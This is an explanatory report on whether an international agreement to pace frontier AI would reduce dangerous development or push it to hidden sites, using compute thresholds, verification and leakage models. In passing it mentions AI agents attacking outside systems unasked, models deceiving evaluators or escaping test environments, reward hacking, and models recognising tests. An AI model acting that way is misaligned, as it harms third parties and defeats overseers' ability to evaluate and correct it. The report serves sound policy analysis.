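# Whether an international AI agreement reduces dangerous work or moves it beyond inspection

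## Agreements to slow frontier AI and how they would be checked

An international pacing agreement would be a deal between states to limit how fast anyone develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), which could mean slowing, capping or halting some of that work. Supporters fear that AI systems will soon improve faster than people can understand or control them, and that no company or country will slow down alone while its rivals carry on. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026. Governments have agreed to talk, AI companies have made voluntary promises, and researchers have written proposals that range from a duty to report large projects to a worldwide halt lasting decades.

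The proposals target dangerous work, meaning AI development that could lead to severe harm, but they differ on which development that includes. Under any of them, a state or company facing a limit may stop the work, or it may continue at a hidden site, in a country outside the agreement, or in a form the rules do not cover. Which of these happens depends on what the agreement restricts and on verification, which is the gathering and weighing of evidence on whether the parties comply.

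### Training, compute and chips

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Training and inference both need computing power, or compute. Specialists measure the amount of compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A limit in FLOP restricts how much calculation may go into a model, however long it takes, while a limit in FLOP/s restricts how much hardware one owner may put together.

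Data centres hold chips of many makes and ages, so analysts convert their total computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same power. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves half that speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in a little over two days, while 16 take about four years.

Inspectors would look first at chips and data centres because the other ingredients of AI are easy to hide. An idea for a better training method can be sent in an email, but frontier work requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme of checks on that fact. Few companies can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch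 a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. The chips also use a lot of electricity, with 10,000 H100-equivalents continuously drawing about 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three jobs. Inspectors must make sure that the chips they already watch are not used for forbidden work, that newly made chips go to watched sites, and that no large stock of older chips remains unreported. At declared sites, which their owners have reported and opened to agreed checks, the proposed tools include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning parts of the reported work to check that the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for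 unreported chips to fail first as forbidden projects get smaller.

Counting chips also misses improvements in algorithms, which account for a good part of AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years, a fixed limit on training compute would allow a model that would have needed about 80 times as much compute at the start. The rate may rise because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The end point of this trend is called recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote in mid-2026 that the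 field had not yet reached that point.

Automated research makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI researchers. They argue that once such a model exists, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive checks because chips also routinely run inference for ordinary customers.

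### The political background in 2026

The vocabulary of the current debate comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people had signed when it came out on 28 July, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The latest count, on 19 September, was 1,386, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

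The signatories want the ability to slow down but do not call for a pause, and they are far from united about the means. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes personal comments, including one from Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. Sawyer signed anyway, reasoning that a planned approach is better than panic in a crisis.

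Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another signatory, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities now. Two things had changed Amodei's mind: the speed-up that came with automated research over the summer, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

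1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree, with government support, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared at the end of November and set out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Under the first two principles, as described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on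 superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new training of a model and before its release, and a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. All five principles concern American law, so the international step remains the least developed part of the plan.

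The US government has shown little enthusiasm for slowing frontier AI. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that on 14 September President Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The administration has since preferred voluntary commitments. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would hire external auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). These commitments do not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

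Chinese officials first objected to what accompanied Amodei's proposal for pacing AI development. The September essay also called for the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, and an editorial in the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a plan to contain China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry had responded to the essay's framing without taking a position on any particular way of pacing development. Chinese regulators do recognise some of the same hazards. A national framework now lists recursive self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, but it is guidance, and China's binding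 rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public.

The two governments have reached a narrower agreement. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, on 25 September, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had written that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also said the two countries expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. By 17 November, neither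 government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Two days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That understanding covers the use of AI but not its development, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

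Much of the American reluctance to slow down depends on the size of the lead over China. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six to seven months but disputes his conclusion. It argues that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without them, so an American slowdown would partly slow them too. On this view, the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. The argument seems sound for a modest slowdown, but it supports a halt of many years much less well. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also doubts that any measured lead would feel large enough to Washington, because fear of China has many sources besides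 model performance.

### Four kinds of agreement

A "pacing" agreement may require parties to declare large training runs, cap the compute they use, restrict particular kinds of research, or halt advanced development. A treaty can combine several of these rules.

**Declaring large training runs.** Parties report training runs above a set size and may continue them. Within the European Union, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The closest proposal for rival powers is the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions later. A duty to declare leaves every project legal, so developers have fairly little reason to hide one, but the duty alone does not slow development.

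A **compute cap** bars parties from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, or from assembling more than a fixed amount of hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list its means of enforcement, which include on-site inspectors, limits on chip production, export controls, and chips that work only under a licence. A cap is comparatively easy to state and measure, but developers can keep improving their methods while staying below it.

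**Restricting kinds of research.** An agreement could restrict what people or AI systems work on. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, suggests that governments specify which activities in automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and compute to other uses, such as safety research or bringing existing AI to more users. AI might still improve much faster under these rules than it does today. IFP wants the US government to use the new dialogue with China to work out joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. It would be hard to distinguish restricted activities from permitted work that uses the same chips and people, and IFP leaves open which activities should be restricted.

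**Halting advanced development.** This type of agreement stops the development of more capable general AI until some condition is met, but lets people keep using existing systems. The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal of this kind.

### The MIRI draft and its thresholds

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that other states would join. An executive council of the two powers governs it, and a technical body runs the checks. Three numbers define most of the rules:

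- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it. Smaller runs are free.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The upper limit is low by present standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would forbid training either model but let people keep using both. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. However, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, would both permit far larger models under licence. The table gives the thresholds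 that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, with FLOP/s converted at 10¹⁵ per H100.

| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Hardware prohibited above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
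| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The strictest ceiling on training, 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, is a thousandth of the loosest, 10²⁷ FLOP. Exceeding the loosest ceiling would take a very large installation, since 100,000 H100s at half speed would need nearly eight months to reach it. A few hundred chips could reach the MIRI ceiling within months, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. The MIRI draft's hardware limit slows violations, because a cluster of 16 H100s would need four years to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. The same cluster would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, however, so enforcing that threshold depends on owners of small clusters reporting what they do.

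The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose AI, though it calls such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. The reason is that if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the smallest clusters that inspectors have to watch will shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and their task would be easier because few people have the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized runs that remain legal, and an unfamiliar method would itself be evidence of forbidden research.

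States outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to more direct ways of disrupting the project. The halt would last until, for example, researchers had a years-long record of success in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

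Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. It would also leave existing chips intact, so a country that openly broke away might reach dangerous abilities quickly, whereas dismantling the chips and factories could hold it back for a decade or more. They accepted that weakness to make the plan less costly. In 2025 they judged that the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it. Amodei described one such advance a year later, a speed-up in automated research.

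### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published another route in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. This long narrative describes what the group thinks governments should do, and the group says it is not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They let the world's stock of computing hardware keep growing but deliberately hold back progress in algorithms, so that most of the remaining improvement comes from hardware, which inspectors can count. The purpose is to let alignment research get ahead of AI research in general. The MIRI draft forbids a body of research, whereas Plan A requires AI ideas to be public. This makes it easier for outsiders to judge the risks but gives a hidden project the same ideas, so the group estimated what such a project could achieve. It also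 sketches a harsher alternative, Plan S, for a much longer stop, which one co-author has said might even be the better plan.

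## What it means to reduce dangerous work rather than move it

An agreement reduces dangerous work if it causes less of that work to be done worldwide. It displaces the work if the restriction causes the work to move to another place, organisation or time, or to take another form. For example, a company that gives up a large training run and does nothing in its place has reduced dangerous work, but it has displaced the work if it trains the same model in a country outside the agreement or reaches the same abilities at home by a method the rules do not cover. Most restrictions would probably do some of both, so it helps to measure how much of the work that leaves inspected sites continues elsewhere.

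Climate economists call it carbon leakage when a cut in one country's emissions causes emissions to rise elsewhere. For example, a carbon tax may push some steel and cement production to countries without the tax. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the decrease at home. If a country cuts its own emissions by 100 tonnes and other countries emit 20 tonnes more as a result, the rate is 20%. The leakage rate of an AI agreement is likewise the increase in dangerous work beyond inspection divided by the decrease in dangerous work open to inspection. Work can be beyond inspection because someone hides it, because it takes place in a country that never joined, or because the rules do not require anyone to report it.

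Leakage could undermine an AI agreement more than a carbon tax, because AI work may become more dangerous when it moves. A hidden project, for instance, has no outside evaluators to notice that a model is deceiving its developers. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so a carbon tax still helps the climate at any leakage rate below 100%. An AI agreement could lose its whole benefit at a far lower rate.

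### Compliance, total work and total risk

Someone who asks whether an agreement works may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Did the parties comply?
2. Did the total amount of dangerous work fall?
3. Did the total risk fall?

Whether developers comply with an agreement is a separate question from whether it reduces dangerous work. Suppose a treaty caps the compute for any one training run, and every developer obeys but uses the resources it saves to improve its algorithms. Dangerous work may still be growing. Now suppose a government closes ten large projects and secretly keeps a small one. It has broken the agreement, yet much less dangerous work is going on than before. Total work can also fall while risk rises, if the most careful developers stop and the least careful carry on in secret. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes the related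 criterion that no measure should systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.

Inspectors collect evidence mainly about compliance. To estimate total work, someone must also estimate the work inspectors do not see, and to estimate total risk, they must also judge how dangerous that unseen work is. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing by its result, as moderating the time at which anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AIs above a specified level of capability. Capability is a better guide to risk than compliance is. But if the jurisdiction is a single country, a project that moves abroad counts as a success under this definition.

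### A simple account of risk

The relation between work and risk can be written in one line:

**risk = a × (inspected work) + b × (uninspected work)**

Here a is the danger of one unit of inspected work, and b is the danger of one unit of uninspected work. A unit can be any fixed amount of restricted work, such as a month of experiments on a thousand chips, as long as a and b use the same unit.

Several things could make a and b differ. IFP describes two ways automated AI research might raise risk. It could bring hazards forward, leaving less time to prepare defences, and it could reduce human oversight. Oversight is probably worse in a hidden project, where no embedded evaluator watches the work and nobody reports incidents to the outside world. The people willing to break an agreement may also be less cautious than those who keep it. But a small hidden project may lag so far behind the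 frontier that its models are less dangerous than the ones inspectors already watch. In that case b could be lower than a, so much depends on how capable such a project could become.

In this example with hypothetical numbers, there are 100 units of inspected work before the agreement, each with a danger of 1, and no hidden work. The agreement cuts the inspected work to 40 units and, through better precautions, lowers the danger of each remaining unit to 0.8. It also causes some work to be hidden, and each hidden unit has a danger of 3.

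| | Inspected units | Danger of each | Hidden units | Danger of each | Total risk | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 | – |
| Agreement, nothing displaced | 40 | 0.8 | 0 | – | 32 | 0% |
| Agreement, some work displaced | 40 | 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 62 | 17% |
| Agreement, gain cancelled | 40 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3 | 100 | 38% |

With 10 hidden units, risk falls from 100 to 62. The hidden work is a fifth of the remaining work but accounts for almost half of the remaining risk. The gain disappears when hidden work carries a risk of 68, the amount the agreement removed from inspected sites. At a risk of 3 per unit, that takes 68 ÷ 3, or about 22.7 hidden units. The agreement took 60 units away from inspected sites, so the break-even leakage rate is 22.7 ÷ 60, or about 38%.

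The same calculation works for any numbers:

**break-even leakage rate = (fall in risk from inspected work) ÷ (b × fall in inspected work)**

If the agreement did not make inspected work safer, the break-even rate would be a ÷ b, or 33% here, so the better precautions raise it by about five percentage points. The danger of hidden work affects the rate much more. At a danger of 10 per unit, fewer than seven hidden units would cancel the gain, a leakage rate of 11%. At a danger of 1, the same as ordinary work before the agreement, it would take 68 hidden units, more than the agreement stopped.

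The formula leaves out how the hidden work is distributed. It gives the same danger for ten units in one laboratory as for one unit in each of ten basements, but the laboratory may reach a dangerous ability that none of the basements would. If most of the risk comes from whichever project first reaches such an ability, b rises steeply with the size of the largest hidden project, and an average danger per unit is misleading. An agreement that scatters illicit work into small pieces may then reduce risk more than its leakage rate suggests.

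### The choice of baseline

In the example, 100 units is both the amount of work before the agreement and the amount there would have been without it. In reality these are different quantities, and the agreement's effect has to be measured against the second.

Suppose the work would have doubled to 200 units over the year without the agreement. The agreement that leaves 40 inspected and 10 hidden units has then reduced risk by 138, although risk fell by only 38 from the year before. Comparing with the year before can also overstate the benefit. If a chip shortage would have cut the work to 60 units anyway, risk would have fallen from 100 to 60 without the agreement. With the agreement it fell only to 62, so the agreement raised risk slightly. In that case the agreement cut inspected work by only 20 units while 10 units were hidden, a leakage rate of 50%. Hidden work should also be compared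 with what would have happened without the agreement, because a military laboratory that would have worked in secret anyway is not a result of it.

Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the agreement, and every method has a weakness. They can extend past trends, but they disagree about what those trends are. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend of improvement, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An agreement that began that month would look more effective to someone who extended Anthropic's trend than to someone who extended Epoch AI's.

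Analysts can also look at countries that stay outside the agreement, but these may not be an unaffected comparison group, because an agreement that slows the leading companies could slow others too. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies learn from American ones and would partly slow down with them. One way they learn is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. Chinese companies can also wait a few months and buy training materials for far less than American companies paid. If an agreement slowed the leaders, work outside it could be less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, which is the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts.

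That leaves the developers' own plans, which analysts can compare with what the developers then did.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that the company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security around the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

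The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a six-week delay in training. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later, or about 5 to 7% of the training delay. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The likely reason is that Anthropic postponed one large run and kept its research going. Lifland's estimate is conditional on this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. While the large run waits, researchers can test new methods on small models and use existing models to write code and run experiments. The run that starts in January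 can use whatever they find. In the terms used here, some of the restricted work has moved to another time, and some has changed form, from training to research.

Restricting the research itself works better in the same model. Amodei also proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 14-day wait is shorter than six weeks, but it recurs with every new model. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, Lifland estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

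Much of the work also escapes these limits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide. During the wait, researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

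All these figures come from one model, so Lifland's results and the similar ones from Gould and Bostock do not confirm each other. The AI Futures Project also argues for a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. The exact number of days is not very reliable, but the mechanism is hard to dispute because Amodei himself describes it.

The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. According to UA.News, Anthropic has used the pause to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It has also begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better monitoring makes the work that continues less dangerous. Better security matters for hidden work too, because anyone who steals a finished model's weights can skip the training. The delay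 may therefore have reduced risk by more than two or three days would suggest, although nobody has estimated how much more.

A claimed reduction also depends on a baseline that outsiders may be unable to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. The post still accepts that the plans changed, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Parties to a treaty would have no such obligation to investors and a stronger motive to exaggerate. A government could announce a huge training programme shortly before negotiations and claim credit for cancelling it. Earlier evidence, such as chip orders and construction contracts,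 would be a more reliable guide to what it had intended.

### Thresholds as stand-ins for danger

Rules have to refer to something inspectors can measure, and inspectors cannot measure danger itself. Most proposals use training compute instead. This works as long as the models that need the most compute are also the most dangerous, and recent evidence from Anthropic makes that less certain.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Agreements that forbid only training runs above 10²⁷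 FLOP would have allowed all of them, though they might have required a licence for some.

Kaplan was describing most, but not all, of the year's models. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, observes that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also shows how quickly a threshold can go out of date. If one of those models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods need only a third of the compute (both numbers are his guesses), a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. backslashN considers the figures bad news for Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them.

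Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects the lower threshold to catch more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He still considers compute a foundation of AI research, but wants regulators to look also at what models can do and how much they speed up research.

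OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different stand-in, pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data that OpenAI had published but objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家 gives figures from his comparison, with a general index of ability in the last column:

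| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, although o1 is far more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest of the four.

Such a limit could also make matters worse. Kaplan warns that developers who may not improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended. They would be following the rules while moving work within the same building into a form that might be more dangerous. Anthropic's automated tests offer some support, as they found less misaligned behaviour in its larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges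 that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because newer models are also more likely to recognise when they are being tested.

Developers could also cheat on the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so appear weaker than it was. They would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a larger set of rules, and they consider it harder to game than requiring companies to argue in writing that their models are safe.

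IFP's thresholds for research activities would track the danger more closely than a count of computing operations does. A team that makes training three times as efficient might use little compute and still fall under the rule. IFP also hopes concrete thresholds would make compromise easier, because people who doubt that research will ever speed up that much could accept a limit they never expect to reach.

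Activities are much harder to observe than chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute between uses. The first comes close to measuring the work that IFP wants to limit, and the second is relevant to how dangerous each unit of that work is. But outsiders need something like employee access to check these figures, and an undeclared site would not report any. Compute leaves more traces that outsiders can look for, such as chip sales and electricity use, but it is a poorer guide to danger. Scher and colleagues combine limits on compute and on research, which covers more of the possible gaps but requires more intrusive checks.

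A poor measure of dangerous work also distorts the measured leakage rate. If a treaty counts only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers switch to runs just below that size, the inspectors' figures will show a large fall in dangerous work and no leakage.

### The argument from displacement

People who think that an agreement would merely move dangerous work have to show more than that some of it would escape. Their argument has four premises:

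1. Demand for the work survives the restriction.
2. The work has somewhere to go.
3. Inspectors would miss it.
4. What they miss is dangerous enough to cancel the gain.

Demand for dangerous work would probably be strong. IFP notes that several frontier companies openly aim to automate AI research, and that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated it could be fully automated by 2028. A limit on compute would also make methods that need less compute more valuable. However, part of the demand comes from fear of rivals. One of Amodei's reasons for refusing to stop is his view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An agreement that verifiably stopped those states too would remove that reason, but not the hope of profit or new medicines. Lifland proposes that the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible and negotiate, and resume only if China's government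 seems determined to race. This part of the demand depends on what each side believes about the other, so good verification could reduce it, and a single discovered violation could bring it back.

Whether dangerous work can move depends on the spare chips, skilled people and willing governments outside the agreement, and on the gaps in its rules. Work can escape inspection because inspectors fail to find the site or because they have no right to examine what happens there. For example, work in a country that never joined may be visible to satellites but closed to inspectors.

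The first three premises determine the leakage rate. In the illustrative example, the agreement removed 60 units of work. If people still want to do 80% of that work, can find a place for 60% of what they want to do, and keep half of the relocated work hidden from inspectors, the leakage rate is 24%. This means 14.4 units continue undetected, assuming that any work the inspectors find stops. Total risk is then 75, so the agreement has lost almost two-thirds of its benefit but is still worth having.

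The argument holds only if the leakage rate exceeds the break-even rate, which depends on how dangerous the hidden work is. At a danger of 3 per unit, the break-even rate is 38%, and three equal shares would have to be about 72% each to reach it. At a danger of 10 per unit, shares of about 48% would be enough.

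## Where restricted work could go

Restricted work could continue at undeclared sites in the agreement's member states, in countries that never joined, or in forms that the rules permit. Companies and armed forces could continue it out of public view. Developers could also postpone it until the agreement ends, then resume it on hardware left idle in the meantime.

### Undeclared sites in member states

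A government that signs an agreement may still cheat because it suspects the other side of cheating. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, adds that a state might race to build superintelligence if it believed it could finish before anyone stopped it. A company might cheat for profit, but it would normally have to deceive its own government as well as foreign inspectors, so a project that a state runs or protects is the greater worry.

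Such a project would need chips that nobody else had counted. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, and suggests a similar share for an American one. The discussion under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% and a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about half of all the compute China has today, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It is such a small share of the world's total only because the scenario assumes that the stock of chips will have grown enormously before the deal.

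The project's main handicap would be having less compute than the companies it was meant to overtake. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts its compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. The project would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because inspectors would monitor what those models do. And it would have to hide its electricity use, about 1.5 gigawatts for 1.5 million H100s at today's efficiency, though later chips should need less.

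### Countries outside the agreement

A country might stay out because it wants superintelligence for itself, or because joining is expensive. The MIRI team points out that the cost of monitoring weighs most on small countries, which have little intelligence capacity of their own. A member state could then secretly move research to a country outside the agreement, a company could rent computing there, and researchers could emigrate there. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of emigrants could greatly help a foreign programme. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut those that pay to comply with it, which would give the complying companies a reason to lobby against joining.

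The MIRI team's main remedy is to deny outsiders advanced chips. The coalition would control exports. It would also gather its members' chips into monitored clusters and check how people use them, so that nobody abroad could use them remotely for forbidden work. The chips that outsiders already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete. This would probably work against most countries if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, since hardly anyone else can make advanced chips. But the plan assumes that these countries have already agreed to join, which is the hardest part of the diplomacy. If China stayed out, it would keep its present chips and its own chip industry.

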